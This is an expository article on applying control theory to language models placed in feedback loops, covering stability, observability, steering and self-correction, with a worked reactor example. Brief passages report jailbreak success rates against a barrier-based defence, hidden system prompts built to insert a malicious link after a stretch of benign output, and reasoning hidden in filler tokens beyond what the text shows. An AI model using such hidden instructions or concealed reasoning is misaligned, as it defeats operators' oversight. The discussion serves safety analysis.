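# Control Theory and Language Models in Control Loops: Stability, Observability and State Estimation

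## The control loop and where a language model sits in it

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that deals with machines that run on feedback, in which a device repeatedly measures a physical process, compares the measurement with a target and issues a correction. Much of its practical value is that engineers can often prove, before anyone switches a machine on, that its temperature, speed or position will stay within stated limits. The usual proof starts from equations for every part of the loop. Since about 2023, engineers have been putting large language models, which are programs trained to continue text, inside such loops, but nobody has usable equations for how these programs respond to the process they help to control. Engineers can often still bound the loop's behaviour without those equations.

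A thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes an office in Yokohama whose air-conditioning normally ran at a fixed target of 23 °C. If the temperature strayed 1.5 °C from the target for three minutes, the system switched to heating or cooling. The room is the plant, the physical process under control. The switching rule is the controller, which turns measurements into commands. A command is an input to the plant, and anything else that changes the temperature, such as sunshine or an open door, is a disturbance. Each command affects the next temperature measurement, which returns to the controller as feedback, so the plant and controller form a closed loop.

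The state of the plant is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how it will evolve. A room's state includes more than its air temperature, because walls and furniture store a lot of heat. If two offices both have air at 22 °C but one has cold walls, their temperatures will diverge. A dynamic model is a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input. In a crude model of a room, the air might lose a tenth of its gap to the outdoor temperature each hour and gain 2 °C if the heater runs. With 23 °C inside and 5 °C outside, the predicted temperature an hour later is 23.2 °C with the heater on and 21.2 °C with it off. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) gives the general form as two equations, f(x, u, w) for the rate of change of the state and y = h(x, w) for the sensor readings, where x is the state, u the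 input and w the disturbance.

Stability means that the state stays near its target, or returns to it, after a disturbance. Observability means that the outputs over time are enough to work out the state. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) defines it as requiring that a finite stretch of outputs determine the initial state uniquely. In the office, this would mean that an hour of air temperatures is enough to work out how cold the walls are. State estimation means working out the state from imperfect measurements. The standard method, set out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), combines the previous estimate with a model of how the state changes and a model of how sensor readings depend on it.

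### What a language model puts out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as next-token predictors by training. Given the text so far, the network computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then gives token i the probability exp(s_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(s_j/T) over all tokens j. The software draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The setting T, called the temperature, controls the spread of the probabilities. At a low T, the software draws the top-scoring token nearly every time.

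Free text is hard to use as a heater command, so engineers can restrict the output to a fixed list of labels. Suppose the list is HEAT, HOLD and COOL, each a single token, and the network gives COOL a probability of 0.64, HOLD 0.12 and HEAT 0.04, with the other 0.20 spread over words that are not commands. The software removes everything that is not on the list and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which gives COOL 0.80, HOLD 0.15 and HEAT 0.05. The heater can now receive only valid commands, but in a room that needs cooling, about one draw in twenty will still be HEAT. Lowering the sampling temperature T would prevent most of these errors, but it does not help when the most probable label is wrong.

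Without such a restriction, the output can be less orderly. In a preliminary trial, Sawada and colleagues asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, how far to open the cooling valves of four rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C, for a target of 22 °C, on a scale from 0 to −100. It answered −30, −20, −60 and −20, which opens the valve further in the room three degrees below the target than in the room one degree above it. Only about 30% of the trials gave numbers with consistent relative sizes. Models have improved much since then, and the same team got steadier answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on its later temperature-setting task.

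### Four places in the loop

Safety depends on how much separates the model's output from the plant. By that measure, a language model can occupy four places in the loop, much the same four that *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) uses to classify the field.

Farthest from the machinery, the model reads text to help estimate the state. Some facts about a plant never pass through a sensor and exist only as sentences in a work order or a phone message. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a pilot from 2025 at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's power grid. Their tool goes through requests to take lines and generators out of service, flags anomalies and extracts which transmission paths a request affects. Which equipment is out of service is part of the grid's state, so this is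 a form of state estimation, if an informal one. The tool only advises, and the operators keep the final decision. Miyoshi, Inoue and Fujimoto (2025), in *Language-Aided State Estimation*, made the link formal, though only for a simulated irrigation canal. They collected real sentences from the public, such as "Almost flooding this is scary!", and converted each one into probabilities over a fixed set of water-level labels, which a conventional estimator could then use. (The language component was a text encoder with a small classifier on top, not a chatbot.)

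In supervisory use, the model sets targets or parameters for a conventional controller, which still runs the plant. In the Yokohama office, Sawada and colleagues gave GPT-4 sensor readings, past data and the occupants' votes on how warm they felt every two hours of the working day, and it proposed a target temperature for each of seven air-conditioning units. The prompt limited the targets to between 18 and 26 °C, the system took the most frequent of ten answers, and human operators checked the result. GPT-4 could also switch a unit off, so setting targets and choosing modes can overlap in practice. Live trials are rare. Of the 15 studies of heating and cooling control that *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) covers, 12 took place entirely in simulation, and the only two live deployments both belong to the Yokohama project. In *ThermoLLM* (2026),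 a newer simulation study, a language model picks heating and cooling targets every 15 minutes for five zones of an office.

A model can also choose among modes or plans. In December 2025 Anthropic's model Claude planned two drives for Perseverance, NASA's rover on Mars. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model used orbital images and slope data to identify boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover covered 210 metres on one day and 246 on the other. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* states that a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so the rover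 could not be steered from Earth during the drives and relied on onboard feedback to avoid hazards.

A language model is most tightly coupled to the control loop when it issues actions directly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces this approach to RT-2, a robot controller that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 by training a vision-language model on robot movements as well as web data. RT-2 divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and outputs an action as a string of integers, one bin number per dimension (*VLMs are Native Action Models*, 2026). It is trained to predict the next token, as ordinary language models are (*Physical AI*, 2026). Many newer systems have dropped the bins. Kadam and Parsa report that the leading ones now attach a separate component that generates smooth, continuous movements, usually several steps at a time, because the large model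 computes only a few times a second and the robot needs commands tens of times a second. While the robot carries out each batch of steps, it is acting on an observation made before the batch began.

Language models have also written commands for a simulated nuclear reactor. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 360 million parameters to write six numbers that specify a movement of the control rods. After training on 100,000 scenarios, 92% of its commands brought the power within 1% of the requested level, compared with 6% after training on 1,000. In each run, the model gave one command, the simulator computed the final power level, and the model received no further measurements. The paper calls this test closed-loop, but in control theory the loop would be considered open, so the result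 provides little evidence about what happens when errors can build on one another.

Eslami and Yu instead classify such systems by what the AI may change while the loop is running: nothing, the controller's parameters, the choice of controller, the wiring between components, or the goal itself. Each level is harder to analyse than the one below. For instance, changing the parameters makes the system's equations vary over time, and changing the controller produces a switched system, whose equations change abruptly. The scheme is useful for choosing the mathematics but less useful for judging danger. RT-2 would be placed at the lowest level because its network stays fixed as it runs, even though it controls the motors.

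### The reactor example

A small invented plant makes the difficulty concrete. Let x be the temperature of a reactor in degrees from its target, and let a language model pick one label a minute. The dynamic model is

x(k+1) = 1.1x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where k counts the minutes, u is +1 for HEAT, 0 for HOLD and −1 for COOL, and w is a disturbance that never exceeds 0.2 in either direction.

Without control, the factor of 1.1 makes a deviation grow by 10% a step, so one degree becomes 2.6 after ten minutes and passes 8 after twenty-two. The plant is therefore open-loop unstable, which *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) defines as having a growth factor greater than 1. Only feedback can stabilize it. If commands could take any size, the simple rule u = −0.6x would work, since 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 and the deviation would halve every minute. But the labels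 fix the size of each command, and COOL lowers the temperature by only one degree.

This puts a limit on what any controller can achieve. If there is no disturbance and the controller applies COOL every minute, the next deviation is 1.1x − 1, which is smaller than x only when x is below 10. At exactly 10, the growth of one degree cancels the cooling. A deviation of 11 grows to 11.1 and then 11.21, and even constant COOL cannot bring it back. If the disturbance instead adds its maximum of 0.2 every minute, the next deviation is 1.1x − 0.8, and the break-even point falls to 8. A deviation of 7.5 then shrinks to 7.45, while one of 8.5 grows to 8.55. Between 8 and 10, recovery depends on the disturbance, so no controller can guarantee it. The corresponding limits on the cold side are −8 and −10.

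### The sceptical argument

There is a natural case against expecting any guarantee once a language model picks the labels:

1. Control theory can guarantee the behaviour of a loop only if it has a dynamic model of each component.
2. A language model has no dynamic model that anyone can use for this purpose.
3. So no guarantee about a loop that contains a language model is possible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises have some merit. Textbook proofs combine equations for every part of the loop, so they fail if one is missing. A language model does have equations, since the network is a definite computation, but they have billions of terms and nobody can summarise what they do. Du and Chan add that analyses of other learned controllers assume a small change in input causes at most a proportionate change in output, and that language models lack this property. For example,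 altering one digit in a prompt might change the output from COOL to HEAT.

Still, that conclusion is too strong. In the worst case, the model starts from the target and answers HEAT every minute while every disturbance also pushes upwards. The deviation after each minute is then 1.2, 2.5, 4.0, 5.6, 7.3 and 9.3. It therefore cannot pass 8 before the sixth minute, whatever the model does, and the only fact about the model used in this calculation is its list of labels. Five safe minutes is a weak guarantee for a reactor, though, and a sceptic could reasonably make the weaker claim that no useful guarantee is possible.

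Premise 1 also fits poorly with how engineers treat disturbances. There is no dynamic model of w in the reactor, and the limit of 8 came from the size of w alone. The missing equations might not matter if someone could put a similar bound on the language model's errors, or block the dangerous ones with a safety filter, which checks each command against a model of the plant and replaces any that could lead out of the safe range. However, the language model's errors are much larger than the disturbances. Answering HEAT when COOL was right shifts the temperature by two degrees, ten times the worst disturbance.

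## In what sense a language model has a dynamic model

A language model has a short, exact dynamic model. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) treats language models as discrete-time stochastic dynamical systems, which advance in steps and partly at random. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations in the form that control engineers use. The sceptic's second premise therefore depends on its qualification that nobody can use this model to prove anything about a plant.

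### The recursion

Let c be the context length, the number of tokens the network can read at once. The state is a window that holds the last c tokens, from the oldest, v_1, to the newest, v_c. At each step t, every token moves along one place and a new one enters at the end:

v_1(t+1) = v_2(t), …, v_(c−1)(t+1) = v_c(t)

v_c(t+1) = π(φ(v_1(t), …, v_c(t)))

Here φ is the network, which turns the window into scores, and π is the rule that turns the scores into one token, usually by a random draw. If a four-token window holds "the room is too" and π selects "cold", the next state is "room is too cold".

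Anyone who has the network's weights can compute φ, so these equations have no unknown terms. The shifting part is linear, and Liu and colleagues point out that it is also nilpotent, which means that if no new tokens arrive, the window is empty after c steps, whatever it held before. Few systems in control theory are this stable, but the shift only moves tokens through the window, and all the difficulty is in φ.

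Measurements also enter through the context window. In the formulation used in *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023), each new token comes either from outside or from the model. For the reactor, the software could write "3.0 degrees above target" into the window and then let the model add one token, the label. If the software starts a fresh prompt every minute, no information carries over from earlier minutes, and the controller reduces to a table that gives the probabilities of HEAT, HOLD and COOL for each reading. With readings to one decimal place between −10 and 10, the table has 201 rows. If the software keeps the old readings and labels in the window, the probabilities depend on the whole history, and a table of them would be unmanageably large.

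Engineers can also join the recursion to the reactor equation and simulate the two together, but each run covers only one sequence of disturbances. Even if w could take only the values −0.2, 0 and 0.2, an hour of operation would allow 3^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^28. For the simple rule u = −0.6x, one line of algebra covers them all. Each minute the deviation halves and the disturbance adds at most 0.2 degrees, so the temperature's greatest possible distance from the target approaches 0.4 degrees. Nobody knows how to do the same algebra with φ.

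### What the equations lack

One reason is the size of the state. The reactor's state is a single number, so it is easy to tell when it is getting closer to zero. A window of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible contents, and there is no natural sense in which one text is closer to the target than another. The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that steadily decreases, and it is hard to see what such a function of a text would be.

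The equations also contain no fixed map between text and physical units. Soatto and colleagues stress that tokens cannot move continuously, and that text gets its meaning from something outside the text. Engineers can supply the map for outputs by wiring COOL to a drop of one degree. Inputs are harder to map, because 2.9 and 3.0 are close as temperatures but share only a decimal point as text, and "a bit warm" in an operator's note has no agreed value.

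φ can also change over time. A reactor's physical parameters drift as the equipment ages, usually slowly enough for engineers to notice. If a supplier replaces the model behind an online service, every row of the label table can change overnight, even though the prompt and the plant are the same. Measurements of a model's behaviour therefore apply only to the version tested, and an operator who relies on them needs either a copy of the weights or a supplier who keeps that version available. Even with fixed weights, the behaviour depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it worked alone and 100 when the prompt also included material from another model.

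### How far the output can move

Control engineers often get by without exact equations if they can bound how strongly a component reacts to its input. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for all inputs x₁ and x₂, so a change in the input causes a change in the output at most K times as large. The rule u = −0.6x has K = 0.6, and a thermometer error of half a degree can shift its command by no more than 0.3. When components act one after another, their bounds multiply.

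Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, have no such bound over all possible inputs because of attention, the operation by which each token's vector takes in information from the others. Attention forms a weighted average of the other vectors, with weights that depend on the product of the receiving vector and each of the others. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the receiving one is y, and the other two are R and −R. The weights are then proportional to exp(yR) and exp(−yR), and the average is R·tanh(yR). At y = 0 the two cancel, but the slope is R², so a small change in y is magnified a hundred times when R = 10 and ten thousand times when R = 100. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no single K works for every input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) traces the problem to this case, in which a zero vector gives equal weight to all the others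 however far apart they are, and proposes a modified attention that has a bound.

Ordinary attention also has a Lipschitz bound if its inputs are restricted to a limited range, though *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction matters little in practice because a model can only receive finitely many token sequences. That is right, so what matters is how large the bound is. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the bound while training models of 145 million parameters. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21% of next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to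 10^264, which is too large to rule out any behaviour that could occur in a reactor.

Newhouse and colleagues got the bound of 10^264 by combining worst cases for each component, so the model need not be that sensitive. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was only 160, which shows that the network was operating far from its worst case. Finding the smallest valid bound is computationally hard, which leaves a wide gap between how the network probably behaves and what anyone can prove about it.

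The missing bound is only part of the difficulty. The thermostat in the Yokohama office has no Lipschitz bound either, since a tiny change in temperature at the threshold switches it from off to cooling. Engineers can still analyse it because they know where the threshold is. A language model that picks labels also has thresholds, but nobody has a list of them, and some may be in places where no engineer would put one.

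### The same prompt twice

At a sampling temperature of zero, π always takes the top-scoring token. Bhargava and colleagues use this setting to treat the model as deterministic, which it would be in exact arithmetic. But computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Language models usually run at much lower precision, where the rounding errors are far larger. A server also processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The scores for an identical prompt can therefore differ slightly between calls.

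Most of the time this changes nothing. But if COOL and HOLD have almost the same score, the small difference can decide between them. In a long answer the effect compounds, because the odd token enters the window and influences every token after it, so two answers can begin identically and then diverge. A controller that asks for a single label gives rounding only one chance to matter, and for most readings the top label will probably win by a wide margin. Near a threshold it is safer to treat the label as random, even at temperature zero. (Software that fixes the order of the additions removes this source of variation, at some cost in speed.)

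### Steering the model with prompts and activations

A separate line of research treats the language model itself as the system to be controlled. Bhargava and colleagues asked which outputs a short prompt can force. For 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, they searched for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make the true next token the model's top choice. They succeeded over 97% of the time with each of three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. When they drew the target at random from the model's full ranking of tokens by likelihood, they reached only 46% of the targets in Falcon-7b, the one model whose figure they highlight. These figures are lower bounds because the search can miss prompts that work. In some cases, a prefix of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

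Those models are old, and an optimiser with access to the network's internals found the successful prompts, so an operator is unlikely to type one by accident. Still, the result is relevant to the Lipschitz question because it shows that small changes in text can cause large changes in output, and that this sensitivity is not just an artefact of loose bounds. This is a reason to keep free text, such as maintenance notes, out of the prompt when a model chooses between HEAT and COOL for a reactor.

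Other researchers act on the activations, the vectors that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat the layers as time steps. Layer k turns the activation z_k into z_(k+1), and the controller may add a correction u_k. They ask whether a fixed matrix, the Jacobian, can stand in for each layer. The Jacobian lists how much each output changes per unit change in each input. If a layer were perfectly linear, its Jacobian would be the same for every prompt.

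In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant directions of 50 Jacobians computed at each layer had a similarity of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the early and late layers. In the middle layers the similarity was around 0.5, even for prompts on the same subject. "Nearly linear" therefore describes the early and late layers fairly well but overstates the linearity of the middle ones. The linear approximation was still good enough for steering. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that trades off deviations from a target against the size of the corrections, cut the share of toxic continuations from Llama-3-8B from 5.14% to 0.12%, with no loss on a general knowledge test.

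They also derive a bound on how far the activations can stray from a reference path. In simplified form, suppose each layer, with its correction, multiplies the deviation by at most r, and the linear approximation is wrong by at most e at each layer. After n layers the deviation is at most

rⁿ × (initial deviation) + e/(1 − r)

provided r is below 1. With r = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the second term is 0.2, however many layers there are. The catch is that part of e grows with the square of the deviation, so the bound is informative only near the reference path. Skifstad and colleagues estimated the constant that governs this growth by taking the largest value in a sample, and the bound then held in all ten test runs. A worse value could exist outside the sample, so this is good evidence that the method works but falls short of a certificate. Their planning also covers a single pass through the layers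 and leaves out the step in which each new token re-enters the window.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* shows that several popular steering methods amount to proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the error. It adds the integral and derivative terms used in ordinary industrial controllers. These methods all require access to the network's internals, which customers of an online service do not have.

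### Self-correction as feedback

A method that needs no such access is to ask the model to check and revise its own answer. In 2026 Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, analysed this as a loop in which the same model is both controller and plant. Each answer is either correct or incorrect, and two rates describe a round of revision. The error correction rate, ECR, is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the error introduction rate, EIR, is the share of right answers that become wrong. If Acc is the accuracy before the round, the accuracy afterwards is

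Acc′ = Acc × (1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc) × ECR

The round helps if Acc′ is greater than Acc, which requires (1 − Acc) × ECR > Acc × EIR. Dividing both sides by EIR × (1 − Acc) gives their rule, to iterate only when

ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc)

For self-checking to raise accuracy, a model that is 75% accurate must fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 95% accuracy, it must fix them at more than 19 times that rate. The most accurate models therefore have the least to gain from checking themselves, because they have few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil.

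If the two rates stay constant, the formula is itself a small, stable dynamic model. Accuracy converges to ECR/(ECR + EIR), and each round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ECR − EIR. With an ECR of 20% and an EIR of 2%, the limit is about 91%. The loop is equally stable for any starting accuracy, but a model that starts at 80% improves to 82.4% after one round, while one that starts at 95% falls to 94.1% because it started above the limit.

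Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of commonsense questions. o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. An EIR of about 0.5% separated the two groups. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to first verify its answer lowered its EIR from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2, which is strong evidence that the loss came from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

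Reitich derives the same break-even condition and shows that the rates depend on much more than the model. On 500 arithmetic problems, giving Llama 3.2 a worked solution by Mistral corrected 32 of its answers but made 114 correct ones wrong, which lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%. Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Rates measured on one mixture of easy and hard problems also gave poor predictions for another. For the reactor, an ECR measured on mathematics problems is therefore no guide to whether a second look will change a wrong HEAT to COOL.

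### Barriers on hidden states

One method borrowed from control theory tries to keep a language model's hidden states (its activations) inside a safe region. It uses a barrier function b(h), which is positive when the hidden state h is safe and negative when it is not. The controller must ensure that b never falls faster than α times its current value, where α is fixed. As b approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of fall, so the state cannot cross the boundary. Safety filters are more usually applied to physical quantities such as a reactor's temperature, where the boundary is a number of degrees.

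*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns the boundary of harmful text in a model's activations from examples, because nobody can write it down directly. The researchers run a model on safe and unsafe responses, record the hidden states and train a small network to tell the two apart. During generation, their method, BarrierSteer, checks each new hidden state and, if necessary, makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition. On Ministral-8B, it reduced the success rate of nine known attacks from 51% to 0.8%, but attacks that adapted to the defence still succeeded about 20% of the time. On Gemma-2-9B, the known attacks had a success rate of zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded 53% of the time.

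The theorem behind the method is sound, but it applies to the learned boundary and a one-step approximation of how the hidden state moves. If the small network has misplaced the boundary, the hidden state can stay on the "safe" side while the model writes something harmful. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees "apply to latent representations rather than providing strict worst-case guarantees for generated text". Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger mathematical result in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, showing that the state keeps a set distance from the boundary. Their proof assumes an idealised transformer with continuous depth and no random sampling, and they note that the guarantees are "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

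### Two loops

All these results concern a loop inside the model, from layer to layer, token to token or draft to draft. The loop that matters for safety runs through the plant, from the temperature to the label and back to the temperature. Either loop can be stable when the other is not. A model that answers HOLD every minute, whatever its prompt, is stable as a text generator but does nothing to stop a deviation in the reactor from growing. Conversely, a model could word its reasoning differently every time and still keep the reactor near its target, as long as it ended with the right label.

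A controller also cannot undo an input it has already applied to the plant. *CyberCorrect* (2026), a self-correction system built on feedback ideas, stores earlier drafts and restores the previous one if a revision makes the errors noticeably worse. After heating a reactor for a minute, a controller has no stored copy of the reactor's earlier state to restore.

Improving the inner loop can harm the outer one. Suppose the deviation is 7.5 degrees, the disturbance is at its worst, and the model's first answer is COOL. If the software acts on that answer at once, the next deviation is 7.45. If it instead holds for a minute while the model checks its answer, the final answer might well be more accurate, but the deviation rises to 8.45, past the 8 degrees beyond which no controller can guarantee recovery.

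## Observability: what can be recovered from text and labels

A controller can correct a deviation only if the deviation affects something it measures. Observability makes this condition precise. Two initial states are indistinguishable if they produce the same outputs forever under the same inputs, and a system is observable if no two different initial states are indistinguishable. *Data-Driven Observability Analysis for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Massiani, Buisson-Fenet and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the outputs must differ within a set number of steps.

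### The rank test for linear systems

In a linear system without inputs, the next state is Ax and the output is Cx, where A and C are fixed matrices. (Known inputs make no difference, because an engineer can calculate their effect and subtract it.) The successive outputs are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on, so each one supplies equations about the initial state x(0). If the state consists of n quantities, the first n outputs give the observability matrix

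O = [C; CA; …; CA^(n−1)]

with the blocks stacked on top of one another. The system is observable exactly when O has rank n, which means that n of the equations are independent. Later outputs add nothing, since their rows are combinations of the earlier ones.

Take an office where a is the air temperature, b is the wall temperature, and only the air has a thermometer. Suppose that each hour

a(k+1) = 0.8a(k) + 0.2b(k)

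b(k+1) = 0.1a(k) + 0.9b(k)

Then C is (1, 0) and CA is (0.8, 0.2). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. If the air starts at 22 °C and is at 21.6 °C an hour later, then 0.8 × 22 + 0.2b = 21.6, so b, the walls' starting temperature, is 20 °C. If the walls had no effect on the air, the 0.2 would be zero, the rank would be 1, and no record of air temperatures, however long, would reveal b.

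The test gives only a yes or no. In this office, an error of 0.1 °C in the second reading shifts the wall estimate by 0.5 °C. With a coupling of 0.002 instead of 0.2, the system would still pass the test, but the same error would shift the estimate by 50 °C.

*When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) gives an equivalent test: every eigenvector of A must affect the sensor reading. An eigenvector is a pattern that keeps its proportions as it grows or shrinks. Massiani and colleagues simulate a system that fails this test because its sensor reads only the difference between two quantities. If both quantities start one unit higher, their later values shift by equal amounts, so the readings are the same as they would have been without the shift.

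### Why the test fails for labels

For nonlinear systems, engineers can build a similar matrix from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the state, but this requires smooth outputs, and labels are not smooth. Suppose a language model reports HIGH when the reactor is more than 3 degrees above target and NORMAL otherwise. The label changes only at the threshold, so its derivative does not exist there and is zero everywhere else. Away from the threshold, the matrix would contain only zeros, even though the label carries some information about the temperature.

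Without derivatives, the remaining method is to search for different states that give the same outputs. Liu and colleagues note that when the states are discrete, the problem reduces to a combinatorial search. This search is easy for a plant with a few hundred possible readings but infeasible for a language model's context window, where any result has to come from the structure of the system.

### Recovering the language model's own state

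In 2024, Liu and colleagues proved an observability theorem that treats the window of c tokens as the state and the generated text as the output. After t steps, an observer can reconstruct the newest t tokens of the window, and after c steps the whole window. The proof takes a few lines. Each output becomes the newest token in the window, so the last t outputs are its newest t tokens, and after c steps the outputs have filled it.

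Strictly, this property is reconstructibility, which concerns the present state, whereas observability concerns the initial one. If the original prompt is visible, the initial state is also known. The result is nearly trivial because the state is a copy of the transcript. Recovering the window does not depend on the theorem's assumption that the network φ and the selection rule π are deterministic, since randomly drawn tokens also appear in the transcript. Determinism matters more when using the window to predict what the model will write next.

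The result does not hold when the model also receives hidden text. Many services put a system prompt, instructions from the supplier, ahead of the user's text. Liu and colleagues tried 100 different system prompts, each a single token, and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of hidden trajectories with identical text made up about 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. When they used averages of ten token vectors as the hidden prompts, the shares were 70% and 15%. A user prompt optimised to expose the differences cut the largest group to about 1% for GPT-2, but not every hidden prompt could be identified.

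These models date from 2019 and 2023, and real system prompts are much longer than one token, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Another experiment is more relevant today. The researchers constructed hidden prompts that made a model's text match the output from a harmless prompt up to a chosen point and then diverge, for example by adding a link to a malicious site. This took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards. A long record of correct labels therefore cannot rule out a hidden instruction that takes effect later.

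Suppliers now hide much more than the system prompt. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens are part of the window. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that customers cannot see these tokens, which may number in the tens of thousands, but can get summaries of them. In its sample request, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and a different model writes the summary that customers can request. The supplier can still read the whole window, but a plant operator who uses such a service cannot, so the theorem's main condition no longer holds for the operator.

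Even a complete transcript may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted filler, such as a fixed list of animal names, between a question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about the problem, yet it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also make its answers satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule without losing accuracy on the main task. In one multiplication test, the gain persisted even when the model could not use the question while processing the filler, so extra calculation does not fully explain it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found information in the activations that could solve an arithmetic problem even when the model's own answer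 was wrong.

None of this contradicts the theorem. Someone with the weights and the full window can recompute every activation, so the state is formally recoverable, but it may still be unintelligible to anyone who reads only the text.

A language model's activations preserve almost all the information in its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all possible weights, different prompts give different activations at the last token, although coarse rounding can create exceptions. They found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations of one layer. But an engineer who sees only the label HEAT, HOLD or COOL gets at most 1.6 bits per decision, so nearly all the information about the prompt is lost.

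The rank test is useful for one family of language models. Mamba and its relatives carry a hidden vector from token to token by a linear update, instead of keeping a window of past text. Nosrati and colleagues describe variants whose matrix structure guarantees full rank. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) interprets high observability in Mamba to mean that the hidden vector strongly affects the scores for the next token. Those scores are smooth, differentiable functions of the vector, but the software then selects a single token, which reduces them to a label again.

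### Recovering the plant's state from labels

As with stability, whether the language model is observable doesn't determine whether the plant is. For example, a model with thousands of hidden reasoning tokens could still report the plant's temperature exactly.

Suppose the reactor runs with HOLD applied throughout and no disturbance, and the model reports HIGH exactly when x exceeds 3. If x starts at 1.0, it reaches 2.85 at minute 11 and 3.14 at minute 12, so HIGH first appears at step 12. If x starts at 1.2, HIGH first appears at step 10. The labels therefore distinguish these two starts, although both read NORMAL from step 0 to step 9. If x starts at 1.05, it reaches only 2.996 by minute 11, so HIGH again first appears at step 12. Since the label then stays HIGH, starts at 1.0 and 1.05 produce the same labels and cannot be distinguished.

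Fan and Tarraf (2016), in *Output Observability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets with Linear Internal Dynamics*, show that this limitation is general. With finite lists of inputs and labels, only finitely many records are possible in a given time. The possible temperatures form a continuum, so some of them must share a record. A longer list of labels makes the groups of temperatures that share a record smaller, but it cannot reduce every group to a single temperature.

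For readings to one decimal place, a search finds that the 201 starts between −10 and 10 produce only 23 different label sequences. The largest group sharing a sequence contains the 101 starts from −10 to 0, which all read NORMAL forever. A reactor that starts one degree too cold is below −10 after 25 minutes, and even constant HEAT cannot then bring it back. Its label never changes. Adding a label LOW for temperatures below −3 raises the number of sequences to 45 and removes that danger, but the 70 starts above 3 still all read HIGH forever.

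Most of the information comes when a label changes. If a sensor reports continuously, a switch from NORMAL to HIGH means that the temperature is exactly 3 degrees. *Moving horizon estimation for discrete-time linear systems with binary sensors* (Battistelli, Chisci and Gherardini, 2016) points out that in discrete time, a switch shows only that the threshold lies between two successive values. The first HIGH therefore means the reactor is between 3 and 3.3 degrees. If the controller continues to hold, that range widens by 10% a minute.

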